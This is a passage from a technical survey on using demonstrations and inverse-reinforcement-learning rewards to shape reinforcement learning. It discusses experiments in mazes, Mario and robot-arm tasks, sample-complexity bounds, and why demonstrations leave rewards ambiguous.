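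They also chose C after seeing the results. In the small grid, the best value was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice, so the bad advice disappeared ten times sooner. An engineer with a newly recovered reward usually doesn't know whether its advice is good or bad. A slow decay makes good advice more useful but prolongs the harm from bad advice.

The scale of the recovered reward matters here too. Pacing forever on the red tiles earns 10 in recovered reward, while the exit is worth at most 1. With C = 100, the best setting on the larger grid, the bias towards pacing outweighs the exit until ξ falls to about 0.1, which takes about 90 attempts. Multiplying the recovered reward by 0.05 would reduce the value of pacing to 0.5, so the agent could prefer the exit as soon as it had learned to reach it.

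### Choosing a method

Bahrpeyma's framework, published in August 2026, sorts methods by the strongest guarantee that still holds after later corrections. It places fixed potentials in the class that preserves the optimal policy exactly. It moves dynamic advice from that class to the lowest one, which contains methods without a formal guarantee. PIES belongs with methods that recover the correct policy in the limit, although Bahrpeyma classes it as guidance rather than reward shaping because the reward doesn't change. The table applies these distinctions to a recovered reward.

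| Method | Optimal policy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the recovered reward directly | Can change | The agent may collect the hint and never finish |
| Static IRL shaping | Unchanged if terminal potentials are 0 | Gives little guidance if the recovered reward is sparse |
| Learned state value as potential | Unchanged for the process that includes the agent's estimates | The hint is poor until the value estimate improves |
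| Dynamic IRL shaping | Can change | Converges towards direct addition |
| Dynamic IRL shaping with the potential added back | Unchanged | Can be slower than learning without a hint |
| PIES | Recovered after the bias ends, given enough exploration | Needs a decay schedule chosen in advance |

Static IRL shaping is the sensible first choice when the recovered reward varies across the states the agent passes through. It needs no second learner, and the only conditions for its guarantee that need attention are that the potential stays fixed and is zero at the end of each attempt. The shaping reward should be scaled small enough that reaching the goal still earns a positive reward.

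If the recovered reward is nearly flat except at the goal, a learned state value is more promising. This fits Bahrpeyma's general advice to start with potentials based on value functions for sparse, single-agent tasks. PIES is a better fit when the recovered reward depends on the action, for example when demonstrations show that braking is right and steering is wrong in the same state. A potential that depends only on the state can't express this preference directly.

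Dynamic IRL shaping is harder to justify when the environment reward has to remain the final objective. Someone who uses it anyway can finish training on the environment reward alone. If the agent's behaviour then changes and its environment return rises, the recovered reward had been leading it away from the task.

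## How well shaping with recovered rewards worked in experiments

The most direct evidence comes from two experiments that Suay and colleagues published in 2016, one in a maze and one in *Super Mario Bros*. They compared static and dynamic IRL shaping with an ordinary reinforcement learner and with two older methods, Human-Agent Transfer and similarity-based shaping, which use demonstrations without inferring a reward. In both tasks the agents with IRL shaping collected more reward during training than the ordinary learner, but their final performance wasn't significantly better.

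### Human-Agent Transfer

Taylor, Suay and Chernova (2011), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Human Demonstrations of Varying Ability*, proposed turning the demonstrations into rules. A person plays the task while a program records each state and action. A rule learner then fits if-then rules that predict the person's action from the state. Finally, the agent learns by trial and error, using the rules in one of three ways:

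- **Value bonus:** the action that the rules suggest gets a fixed bonus in the agent's value estimates, and the agent may have to follow the rules for an initial period.
- **Extra action:** the agent can choose "do what the rules suggest" as an additional action.
- **Probabilistic policy reuse:** the agent follows the rules with a probability that falls over time.

The test used Keepaway, a simulated football game in which three players try to keep the ball from two opponents. According to Suay, 20 demonstrated games, totalling less than three minutes of play, produced four rules. An agent that only followed these rules played badly, but using them as hints helped agents learn faster. An ordinary learner needed 13.5 simulated hours to keep the ball for 14 seconds on average. Learners given the hints needed 10.1 hours with the value bonus, 8.6 with the extra action and 7.9 with policy reuse.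 Only the extra action significantly improved final performance, from 14.3 seconds to 16.0.

The rules were useful even when the demonstrator played badly. One person played normally, then at about five times normal speed, and then without one of the three actions. The handicaps cut the average game from 10.5 seconds to 4.3 and 5.2 seconds, respectively. Agents learned more slowly from the handicapped games than from the normal ones, but still faster than agents with no demonstrations.

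### Similarity-based shaping

Brys and colleagues skipped the rules and built a potential from the recorded steps themselves. An action gets a high potential if the demonstrator took it in a similar state:

Φ(s, a) = max exp(−|s − s_d|²/(2σ))

The maximum is over all demonstrated states s_d in which the demonstrator took action a, and each state variable runs from 0 to 1. In cart-pole, where σ was 0.2, a state that differs from a demonstrated one in a single variable gets a potential of 0.80 if the difference is 0.3 and 0.08 if it is 1. The agent can use this potential for shaping rewards, for the starting values in its table, or for both.

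Because this potential depends on the action, the policy guarantee holds only if the agent adds the potential back when it chooses an action, as with dynamic advice.

In cart-pole, Brys and colleagues took demonstrations from a nearly optimal agent that made 5% of its moves at random. With 128 recorded steps, similarity-based shaping learned much faster than an unshaped agent. Human-Agent Transfer did worse because 128 steps weren't enough to fit a useful classifier. With the longest demonstrations, up to 4,096 steps, Human-Agent Transfer did better than similarity-based shaping, and even the classifier on its own did too. Brys and colleagues explain that the classifier smoothed out the random moves, while similarity-based shaping encouraged the agent to repeat them.

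In *Mario*, Brys and colleagues gave the agent a single demonstration from one of four players: a weak learning agent (962 points on average), a simple hand-written program (1,250), a person (1,924) or a nearly optimal agent (2,619). Similarity-based shaping matched or beat the other methods with each of them. However, they used the potential only to set the starting values, because adding shaping rewards made the method less effective. The result therefore supports using demonstrations as a starting point, but provides little evidence about shaping rewards. They chose the parameters by hand after preliminary experiments and say the method needs some tuning.

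### A first comparison on three small tasks

In *Reward Shaping by Demonstration* (2015), Suay and colleagues compared this Gaussian potential with one recovered by relative-entropy IRL. They tested both on cart-pole, mountain car (where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley) and puddle world (where the agent has to reach a goal while avoiding puddles). They found that the Gaussian potential could speed up learning by capturing local information, while the relative-entropy potential could be more resilient to bad demonstrations.

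That trade-off makes sense given how the two potentials work. Under the Gaussian method, every recorded step raises the potential around it, so a mistaken step raises it in the wrong place. Relative-entropy IRL uses only feature counts averaged over all the demonstrations, so a few mistakes barely change the weights. But a weighted sum of a few features can't single out a particular spot where the demonstrator did something important.

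### The maze

For the larger comparison in 2016, Suay and colleagues used a maze whose horizontal and vertical coordinates run from 0 to 1. The agent moved 0.02 per step. It lost 1 point per step and 10 for hitting a wall, and gained 10 at the exit. An attempt failed if the agent had not reached the exit after 6,000 steps. Suay, who had also built the maze, recorded ten demonstrations with an average score of −327.5. Each method had 25 training runs of 150 attempts.

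| Method | First attempt | Last attempt | Total reward | Attempts to pass the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | −3,730 | −223 | −151,526 | 110 |
| Static IRL shaping | −7,973 | −166 | −93,592 | 90 |
| Dynamic IRL shaping | −3,494 | −268 | −113,689 | 115 |
| Human-Agent Transfer | −165 | −222 | −150,141 | 135 |
| Similarity-based shaping | −324 | −186 | −159,635 | 136 |

Static shaping reduced the total loss by 38% and dynamic shaping by 25%. These differences are far too large to be due to chance. The differences in the last attempt are another matter, since none of them was statistically significant. The closest was static shaping against no shaping, with a p-value of 0.052. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were really equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant below 0.05.)

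Static shaping had the best total despite the worst start. Even 6,000 ordinary steps lose only 6,000 points, so an average of −7,973 on the first attempt means these agents hit walls at least about 200 times. The recovered reward was probably responsible, because a reward shaped like a tilted plane over the two coordinates would pull the agent straight into any wall in its way. This hardly matters in a simulation, where the agent soon learns to avoid the walls, but a real robot might not survive the first attempt.

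Suay and colleagues write that dynamic shaping led to faster learning in both tasks, but in the maze this depends on the measure. Agents with dynamic shaping lost fewer points in total than unshaped agents, yet they took 115 attempts to outperform the demonstrator, compared with 110 for the unshaped agents.

The two older methods, by contrast, began about as well as the demonstrator or better, then deteriorated. Suay and colleagues attributed this to the penalty of 1 per step. If an agent's estimates for untried actions start near 0 and even a good route scores about −166, the agent comes to prefer almost anything it hasn't tried. Guidance from the demonstrations delays this exploration but doesn't remove the need for it.

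All five methods eventually beat the demonstrator, but the comparison may be unfair because the person seems to have moved in smaller steps than the agent. Suay reports that the shortest route has a length of 2.665 and that the demonstrated routes were 27.4% longer on average, or about 3.40. The demonstrations averaged 337.5 steps, so the person seems to have moved only about 0.01 per step, half the agent's stated step size. An agent retracing the person's route in steps of 0.02 would need about 170 steps and would score −160, which is close to Human-Agent Transfer's score on its first attempt, when it was mostly copying the person. The thesis doesn't mention a difference in step size, but the figures are hard to reconcile without one. The comparison between methods is unaffected, because all of them had to beat the same score.

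The experiments also don't compare the recovered reward with a hand-written one. A reward that is linear in two coordinates has only two weights, so anyone who knows where the exit is could quickly write a similar one. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the demonstrations and the IRL step contributed.

### Mario

*Mario* was a harder test. The agent observed 27 variables, chose among 12 actions and played a new, randomly generated level on every attempt. It gained 1,024 points for finishing a level and lost 512 for dying, with smaller amounts for coins, enemies and power-ups. The experiment again used ten human demonstrations, which averaged 1,224 points, and gave each method ten training runs of 20,000 attempts.

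| Method | First attempt | Final score | Total reward (millions) | Attempts to pass the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | −425 | 1,410 | 20.1 | 11,000 |
| Static IRL shaping | −44 | 1,432 | 22.3 | 10,000 |
| Dynamic IRL shaping | −391 | 1,399 | 25.7 | 4,000 |
| Human-Agent Transfer | −457 | 867 | 13.3 | never |
| Similarity-based shaping | 130 | 1,268 | 22.3 | 12,000 |

Dynamic shaping was the best method. It collected 28% more total reward than no shaping and passed the demonstrator in fewer than half as many attempts. Its IRL fit used only the first 953 observations of each demonstration, while the older methods used the demonstrations in full.

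Static shaping made a much smaller difference. It collected 11% more reward in total than learning without shaping (p = 0.001) and passed the demonstrator only slightly sooner. In Suay and colleagues' own test, static and similarity-based shaping had almost identical totals (p = 0.98). This contradicts their statement that static shaping collected significantly more reward than every method except dynamic shaping. It also contradicts the claim in their introduction that both IRL methods collected significantly more reward than the other techniques in both tasks, with p-values below 0.0001.

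The claims about final scores have even less support. Suay and colleagues state that static shaping, dynamic shaping and no shaping all ended significantly better than the two older methods. But only two of these six comparisons were significant: static and dynamic shaping each beat similarity-based shaping. The static shaping result was also marginal (p = 0.04), which is weak evidence when the two experiments together involved 60 such tests.

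The tests on final scores don't fit the reported averages either. No shaping finished 543 points ahead of Human-Agent Transfer with a p-value of 0.72, while similarity-based shaping finished only 401 points ahead of it with a p-value of 0.02. Very erratic scores without shaping can't explain this, because the 143-point gap between no shaping and similarity-based shaping was nearly significant (p = 0.06). The 401-point and 143-point results together imply a p-value below 0.01 for the 543-point difference. Perhaps the averages cover many attempts and the tests cover only the last one. Whatever the reason, the final scores are not a sound basis for ranking the methods. The tests on total reward are consistent with the averages, so the main result for dynamic shaping still stands.

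### Why the better method differed between the tasks

Static shaping worked better in the maze, while dynamic shaping worked better in *Mario*. Suay and colleagues suggest that the maze was too simple for dynamic shaping's second learner to help. They think that it was hard to recover a good reward for every part of *Mario*'s large state space, and that the second learner helped there by generalising.

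The features are another possible explanation. In the maze, they were the agent's coordinates, which measure progress towards the exit reasonably well. In *Mario*, the 27 variables described which way the character was moving, whether it was on the ground, and where the nearest enemies and obstacles were, but none of them measured how far it had got through the level.

Suppose the recovered reward is 1 for moving right and 0 otherwise. With the discount factor of 0.9 used in the experiment, static shaping gives 0.9 when the character starts to move right, then 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 for each further step to the right. Dynamic shaping converges towards giving the full 1 for every step to the right, a much stronger incentive to reach the end of the level. It can do this only because it lacks the policy guarantee that Suay and colleagues claimed for it. In *Mario*, where moving right is nearly always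 a good idea, losing the guarantee may have been harmless or even helpful.

Nobody has tested this explanation. A simple check would be to add the recovered reward directly to the environment reward in *Mario*. If the agent learned as quickly as it did with dynamic shaping, the second learner would be unnecessary. Another check would be to give static shaping a feature for the distance travelled.

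The tests with shortened demonstrations also used dynamic shaping. Total reward rose with each increase in demonstration length, from 100 to 500 to 953 observations (p < 0.001), but the final scores didn't differ significantly (all p > 0.25). Suay and colleagues conclude that 20,000 attempts were enough for the environment reward to make up for the shorter demonstrations.

### How strong the comparison was

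Human-Agent Transfer did badly in *Mario*, but in that 2016 comparison Suay and colleagues tested it with the value bonus rather than policy reuse, the version that had looked most reliable in Keepaway. In the Keepaway experiments, agents using the other methods sometimes started well and then failed to improve, perhaps because they had got stuck. Suay never saw this with policy reuse and used only that version for the remaining Keepaway experiments. Suay also suggests that the 27 variables in *Mario* may be too many for the rule learner, which had handled 13 in Keepaway.

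Later work also moved away from fixed rules. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reuse of Prior Knowledge* (2018) reports weaknesses in both Human-Agent Transfer and its successor, CHAT. It proposes DRoP, which uses performance during training to estimate confidence in the demonstrator's knowledge and adjusts its use of that knowledge accordingly.

Suay acknowledges two other limits. The authors provided the demonstrations themselves, and they did not search exhaustively for the best parameters for each learner. In the maze, the scale of the hint was 100 for the shaping methods and 10 for Human-Agent Transfer, and different values might have changed the ranking.

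The published description of the IRL fit can't be right, because Suay and colleagues describe the reference distribution, Q, as the distribution of the expert's own trajectories, which would leave every weight at 0. Suay repeats this description in the thesis chapter on the experiments, but in an earlier chapter describes Q as the user's choice and recommends a uniform distribution for the most informative weights.

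The static agents behaved very differently from the unshaped ones, so the weights can't all have been 0. The program may have used the uniform distribution from the earlier chapter or departed from the algorithm in some other way. Suay and colleagues don't report the sampling policy, the number of sampled trajectories, the tolerance or the recovered weights, so others couldn't reproduce the fit from their account. The experiments show that some linear reward fitted to demonstrations sped up learning, but they are weaker evidence for relative-entropy IRL in particular.

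### Learning a potential for real robots

The tasks so far were all simulated. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations to shape learning on a real robot arm. Their method, FLORA, learns a potential from five video demonstrations but does not use IRL.

FLORA first tracks points on the gripper and the relevant objects and expresses their positions relative to an object in the scene, so that moving the camera or the object changes little. A language model divides the task into stages and labels the frames of each video. It then writes short programs that turn the tracked positions into a potential. An optimiser tunes the numbers in each program, such as thresholds and weights, and the language model revises the best programs. Three criteria determine the score of a program on the demonstrations:

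- how often it identifies the labelled stage correctly
- how consistently the potential rises over time
- how often the resulting shaping reward is at least 0

Relative-entropy IRL looks for a reward that would make the demonstrator's behaviour likely compared with a baseline. FLORA fits its potential without a baseline or sampled attempts. It assumes that a demonstrator gets steadily closer to the goal, so later frames should have higher potentials. This avoids a weakness of static IRL shaping, which uses a reward for single steps as if it measured progress. But the assumption would fit poorly if the demonstrator wandered or had to start again.

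Xu and colleagues also added milestones. With ordinary shaping, a robot that lifts an object and then drops it gains potential and then loses it, so it gets the same return as a robot that never touched the object. FLORA records the highest level of potential reached so far and gives a bonus for each new level, and the robot keeps that bonus even if it later makes a mistake.

The milestones provably leave the optimal policy unchanged, because the bonuses are differences in a potential. This guarantee still requires the program to set the milestone potential to 0 at the end of each attempt. Otherwise, a failed attempt can keep part of its bonus. Setting the potential to 0 takes the bonus away on the last step. The milestones can therefore make early learning easier, but they can't permanently reward partial success without losing the guarantee.

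In simulation, Xu and colleagues trained agents on eight tasks from Meta-World, a standard set of robot-arm problems. FLORA's success rate was 96% on the four simple tasks. On the four difficult ones it was 42%, about twice that of the best alternative. On the real arm, they compared FLORA with a plain success-or-failure reward and with ReWiND, a neural-network reward model also trained on a large collection of robot data. The table shows successes in 20 test attempts.

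| Task | Training time | Success-or-failure reward | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a box | 20 min | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Insert a peg | 20 min | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Unscrew a bulb | 20 min | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a box | 60 min | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Insert a peg | 60 min | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Unscrew a bulb | 60 min | 0 | 0 | 9 |

ReWiND had caught up with FLORA on the first two tasks after 40 minutes, so FLORA's advantage there was speed. Demonstrations also helped to initialise the policies (five for the first two tasks and 20 for the bulb), so the agents didn't learn from shaping alone.

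FLORA's reward also worked in new conditions without refitting. Xu and colleagues moved the box, turned the camera by nearly 45 degrees or substituted a different box, and then trained a new policy for 30 minutes with the same reward. FLORA succeeded in 15 to 20 of 20 attempts in each of the five variations. ReWiND succeeded in 10 of 20 when the box had moved a short distance, and in two or none in the other variations.

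Xu and colleagues also tested a neural network in place of the short program, training it on the same tracked positions and the same three criteria. The network's potential correlated slightly better with progress in successful attempts (0.99 versus 0.97 for the program), but its ranking of successful, partly successful and random attempts correlated less well with the true ranking (0.60 versus 0.80). A potential that fits the demonstrations almost perfectly can still guide the agent poorly when the agent does something the demonstrator never did.

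Xu and colleagues showed that shaping from a few demonstrations can work on real hardware. They didn't compare FLORA with a reward recovered by IRL, so their results don't show whether relative-entropy IRL could have supplied the shaping potential.

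## When there are few demonstrations

In *Mario*, Suay and colleagues gave their agents ten demonstrations, and each agent then practised for 20,000 attempts. Whether that is "sample-efficient" depends on which number matters, since a method can need few demonstrations and many attempts, or the reverse. Demonstrations take a person's time, while the agent's own attempts and the trajectories sampled for the fit take computer time or wear out a robot.

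Published results don't always distinguish demonstrations from environment samples. In the racetrack experiment, Boularias and colleagues varied only the number of sampled trajectories for the IRL methods, but labelled the horizontal axis "Number of trajectories in the demonstration", which is correct only for the nearest-neighbour classifier. The 1/ε² guarantee from Renard and colleagues is also in terms of environment samples. It requires longer recordings as the target error ε shrinks (about 69 more steps for each halving when γ = 0.99), but has no term for the number of recordings.

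Extra attempts can't make up for having too few demonstrations. In the exit example (90% success for the person, 10% for the baseline), suppose the engineer has unlimited attempts, so the demonstrations are the only source of error. If the engineer has ten recordings, all ten will be successes 35% of the time, and exact matching then makes the exit's weight infinite. Exactly nine will be successes 39% of the time, which gives the correct weight of 4.39. The other 26% of the time, eight or fewer will be successes, and the weight is at most 3.58.

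### The tolerance in numbers

The tolerance is there to absorb this kind of error. For a feature that occurs at most once per attempt, the formula in Boularias and colleagues at 95% confidence reduces to

ε = √(ln 20/(2n)) ≈ 1.22/√n

where n is the number of demonstrations. The table applies it to the exit example, assuming that the recordings show exactly 90% success.

| Demonstrations | Tolerance | Model reaches the exit | Weight on the exit |
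|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | 51% | 2.25 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 78% | 3.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 86% | 4.02 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 90% | 4.39 |

With ten demonstrations, the weight is about half its true size, but the exit still gets a clear reward because the person and the baseline differ so much. Weaker preferences get no weight, because a weight stays at 0 unless the gap between the demonstrated count and the model's count is larger than the tolerance. A gap of g therefore produces a nonzero weight only with more than about 1.5/g² demonstrations.

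Suppose the person prefers the left corridor because it is better lit and takes it 80% of the time, while the baseline takes it half the time. The gap is 0.3, so the preference has a weight of 0 until there are 17 demonstrations. Its weight is 0.74 with 100 demonstrations and 1.16 with 1,000, compared with 1.39 for exact matching. If the person took the left corridor only 60% of the time, the weight would stay at 0 until there were 150 demonstrations. This caution is partly justified, because someone with no preference would go left in eight or more of ten demonstrations about 5% of the time.

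For features that can be active on every step, the tolerance is much harder to justify. With 100 steps and γ = 0.99, such a feature can have a count of up to about 64, and with ten demonstrations its tolerance is about 25. If the person touches a wall on 10% of steps and the baseline does so on 40%, the counts are roughly 6 and 25. The gap of 19 is within the tolerance, so this fourfold difference in behaviour does not affect the fit.

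The tolerance is so large because Hoeffding's bound, the inequality behind the formula, allows for the worst case, in which the count swings between 0 and 64 from one recording to the next. Real counts usually vary far less. If their standard deviation over the ten recordings is 3, the standard error of the average is about 1, and a tolerance of 2 would be more sensible than 25. For a feature that either occurs or doesn't, an exact binomial calculation also gives a slightly tighter tolerance than Hoeffding's bound. With nine successes in ten, the tolerance is 0.29 on the lower side, which raises the exit's weight from 2.25 to 2.63.

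Boularias and colleagues don't report the value of δ, but they presumably used smaller tolerances than the formula gives at 95% confidence. Those larger tolerances would have set the finish line's weight to 0 on the racetrack, yet the researchers recovered a reward close to the true one.

The paper's wording makes it easy to mistake δ for the error rate instead of the confidence level. A programmer who wants a 5% error rate and enters δ = 0.05 gets a tolerance of 0.05 for ten demonstrations instead of 0.39. A tolerance this small no longer filters out chance, so the method would again infer a reward for left turns from the person who turned left in 11 of 20 recordings.

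Even with the right δ, the model is only guaranteed to be within 2ε of the person's long-run behaviour, because the model may differ from the recordings by ε and the recordings may differ from the long-run behaviour by another ε. For ten demonstrations, 2ε is 0.77.

The formula also treats each feature separately. Ball-in-a-cup had 290 features, and if each has a 5% chance of falling outside its tolerance, up to 14 or 15 will do so on average. To keep the chance of even one such error below 5%, an engineer can divide the 5% by 290, which replaces ln 20 with ln 5,800 in the formula. The tolerance for ten demonstrations then rises from 0.39 to 0.66, and it takes 29 demonstrations to bring it back to 0.39.

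### How quickly the error falls

Hoeffding's bound concerns the feature counts. How far the reward and the behaviour can be off is a separate question, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the sharpest current answer for linear rewards. They study a form of maximum causal entropy IRL, which fits the weights by minimising

L(θ) = J*(θ) − θ·f̂

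Here f̂ is the vector of demonstrated counts, and J*(θ) is the highest achievable value of expected reward plus β times the policy's entropy. This fit is the same as relative-entropy IRL with an exactly computed Z(θ) when outcomes are deterministic, the baseline is uniform, β is 1 and there is no tolerance.

Let θ* be the weights that unlimited demonstrations would give and θ̂ the weights fitted from n of them. The theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

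(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ*) ≤ C [d* ln(1/δ)/n + B² ln²(1/δ)/(m n²)]

H is the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ*, so it measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. m is its smallest eigenvalue, B is an upper bound on the size of the feature counts, and C is a fixed constant. The effective dimension d* measures how noisy the demonstrated counts are relative to the curvature. If outcomes are deterministic and the expert follows some reward of this form, d* is β times the number of features.

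The same expression, divided by β, bounds how much worse the fitted model is than the best model with those features at predicting the expert, measured in relative entropy. Both errors therefore fall as 1/n. Earlier results gave a rate of 1/√n for the loss, and the guarantees for recovering the weights required the expert to cover all the states.

The improvement comes from the curvature of the loss. The demonstrated counts have an error of order 1/√n, which tilts the loss slightly. This moves its minimum by a distance proportional to the tilt, so the weights are also off by order 1/√n. But near the minimum the loss grows with the square of the distance, so it is off by only order 1/n. Most of the proof shows that the curvature can't change abruptly between θ* and θ̂.

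The 1/n rate applies to the *squared* error of the weights, so halving the error in a weight takes four times as many demonstrations. In the exit example, the curvature is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the typical error of the weight is about 1/√(0.09n). The table compares this error with the error that the 95% tolerance introduces by shrinking the weight.

| Demonstrations | Typical error without a tolerance | Error from the tolerance |
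|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The tolerance harms the result more than the noise it is meant to protect against. However, the first row makes exact matching look better than it is, because it leaves out the 35% chance of an infinite weight. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour avoid infinite weights by setting a maximum length for θ.

The theorem is much less useful for calculating how many demonstrations to record. It applies only above a minimum n, which grows as the curvature shrinks. With the constants in the proof and δ = 0.05, the exit example needs about 820 demonstrations. At 1,000, the proof guarantees that the weight is within 0.74 of its true value, a bound seven times the typical error. A second version of the theorem has no minimum n, but its bound is even looser.

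Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can guarantee a squared error below a constant times βd/n, where d is the number of features, even if the true weights are already known to within a small region. When outcomes are deterministic and the expert fits the model, this lower bound matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors, so another algorithm can't do much better without extra information.

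Random outcomes make the problem harder because they add noise to the demonstrated counts and raise d*. Fitting the probabilities of the expert's individual actions might avoid the extra noise, but it makes the loss non-convex. In a two-state example, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour found two reward settings with losses of 1.29 and 1.48, and a loss of 1.64 halfway between them. An optimiser could get stuck on either side. Nobody knows yet whether any method is both statistically optimal and practical to compute when outcomes are random.

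Several of the theorem's assumptions don't hold for the 2011 algorithm. The theorem assumes that the demonstrations are independent and that the best policy for each candidate reward is computed exactly. Relative-entropy IRL uses reweighted samples instead of computing that policy, so a low effective sample size adds error that the theorem doesn't cover.

IRL also does not necessarily need fewer demonstrations than behavioural cloning. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that cloning achieves the same d/n rate when a formula with d features describes the policy. IRL has the advantage when the reward is simple and the policy is complicated. In a maze, for example, a single feature for reaching the exit describes the reward, while the policy has to specify which way to turn at every junction.

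### One long recording and flexible rewards

Sometimes the data are a single long recording, such as a day of driving, in which consecutive steps are far from independent. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) analyse this case in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*. They first estimate the expert's policy, as behavioural cloning does, and then calculate a reward from it.

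Their bounds depend on N/t, where N is the number of recorded steps and t is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the process's state is nearly independent of its earlier state. A recording of 10,000 steps with a mixing time of 100 is equivalent to about 100 independent observations. If a limited number of parameters can describe the policy, the squared error of the reward falls as t/N, apart from logarithmic factors. This matches the 1/n rate for separate trajectories.

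Without such a description, the rate depends heavily on the number of state variables. If we assume only that the expert's action values change smoothly from state to state (formally, that their first derivatives are bounded), the squared error falls as N to the power −2/(2 + d), where d is now the number of variables. Halving the squared error then takes four times as much data with two variables and about 23,000 times as much with 27, the number in *Mario*. Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so only stronger assumptions, such as a linear reward with a few features, can improve the rate.

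They also require the expert to take every action in every state with at least some minimum probability. An expert who never walks into walls breaks this condition, and the bound gets worse as the minimum approaches 0.

### What more demonstrations can't settle

All these rates describe how fast the estimate approaches what unlimited demonstrations would show, and unlimited demonstrations still don't determine the reward. Belomestny and colleagues write the full set of rewards that explain a policy π as

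R(s, a) = β ln π(a|s) + f(s) − γE[f(s′)]

where f can be any function of the state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch had derived this description in 2021, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended it to continuous states and actions. The last two terms are a potential-based shaping reward with Φ = −f. The property that makes shaping safe therefore makes IRL ambiguous: a reward that leaves behaviour unchanged also leaves no trace in the demonstrations.

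Suppose a person is in a lobby where the left door leads to room A and the right door leads to room B. In either room, the person can wait or press a button, and then the attempt ends. They go left 80% of the time, and in both rooms they wait and press equally often. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, a reward of 1.39 for stepping left fits this behavior exactly. So does a reward of 1.54 for being in room A, because 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39. Even a million recordings could not distinguish the two rewards, because both give the same probability for every choice.

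In the same building, the difference is harmless for an agent that trains only on the recovered reward, but it matters for static IRL shaping, which uses the recovered reward as the potential. The reward for room A gives room A a high potential, while the reward for stepping left can't serve as a potential because it isn't a function of the state. Shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged in either case, but how much it helps depends on which of the equivalent rewards the fit happens to return.

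Features that always occur together cause a similar problem within a linear reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the combinations of weights that demonstrations can't determine are exactly the directions in which H is flat. These directions are the same for all weights, so an engineer can look for them before fitting anything. If outcomes are deterministic and all attempts start in one cell, the engineer only needs to compute the covariance matrix of the feature counts over the baseline's attempts. For the exit and the tile that every successful route crosses, all four entries are 0.09, so the eigenvalues are 0.18 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to moving weight from the tile to the exit.

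A unique fit can also be misleading. Suppose half of the baseline's successful attempts reach the exit along red tiles and half along plain ones, and another 20% of its attempts cross red tiles without finding the exit. The person always takes the red route to the exit because it is shorter, but no feature records distance. If both the exit and red tiles appear in 90% of the recordings, exact matching gives the exit a weight of 3.8 and red tiles a weight of 2.4. More recordings in the same maze would make the weight on red more precise but would not correct it.

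In principle, collecting more demonstrations solves the problem of states the person rarely visits, since the entropy model gives every action some probability. In practice, the number needed can be too large to collect. If the person enters the south wing in one attempt out of 1,000, 100 recordings have a 90% chance of never showing it, and even 1,000 recordings leave a typical error of about 1 in the weight of a feature that marks the wing. This is consistent with the theorem, which measures errors through H, and H gives very little weight to errors in that direction. The theorem therefore doesn't need to assume that the person visits every state, but it guarantees little about the states the person avoids.

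### Changing the environment or fixing a convention

Swapping the rooms behind the doors would distinguish the two explanations in the lobby. A person who likes room A would now go right 80% of the time, while a person who likes stepping left would keep going left. Changing the discount factor would also distinguish them, because the reward in room A arrives one step later than the reward for stepping left. Cao and colleagues proved that demonstrations of the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine that reward up to a constant.

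A new layout solves the other problems too. Moving the tile away from the exit separates those two features, and a maze in which the red route is longer would show that the person doesn't care about red. The person must pursue the same goal in the new layout, which is easier to arrange in a maze than on a road.

When a second environment isn't available, an engineer can choose among the equivalent rewards by convention. Belomestny and colleagues choose the one with the smallest average square over the states and actions in the expert's behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) introduces a method called GenPQR, which lets the engineer fix a weighted average of the rewards in each state:

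Σₐ μ(a|s) R(s, a) = g(s)

The engineer supplies the weights μ and the values g. The simplest version sets the reward of one action, such as doing nothing, to 0 everywhere. GenPQR then recovers the reward in three steps:

1. Train a classifier to estimate the expert's action probabilities π(a|s).
2. Estimate Q(s, a), the expected discounted total of ln π − g for an agent that takes action a and then acts according to μ.
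3. Set R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ μ(a′|s)Q(s, a′) + g(s), where the sum runs over the actions a′.

The result is unique if the expert gives every action a positive probability and the data cover the states that those actions lead to. In the lobby, setting the rewards for waiting and for going right to 0 gives 1.39 for stepping left and 0 for everything else. The convention produces a single answer without adding evidence about which answer is true. If the person likes room A, this answer is wrong, and an agent that relied on it would go the wrong way after the swap.

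Many uses don't require choosing one reward. The same paper proves that all the equivalent rewards give the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the environment and the discount factor don't change. Even ln π(a|s), taken directly from the classifier, is enough for this comparison. The choice of convention matters when the engineer wants to interpret the reward or use it in a new setting.

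### Getting more from each demonstration

The easiest remedy for a shortage of demonstrations is to use fewer features. With deterministic outcomes, β = 1 and a model that fits the expert, each feature adds about 1/(2n) to the expected relative entropy between the expert and the fitted model. With ten demonstrations that is 0.05 per feature, so a feature is worth including only if omitting it would make the model's predictions worse by more than 0.05. Three features add 0.15 in total, while 290 would add 14.5 if the formula still held with so few demonstrations. The L1 penalty avoids part of this increase by setting most of the weights to 0. An engineer who knows that two features should matter equally, such as bumping into the left and right walls, can also merge them.

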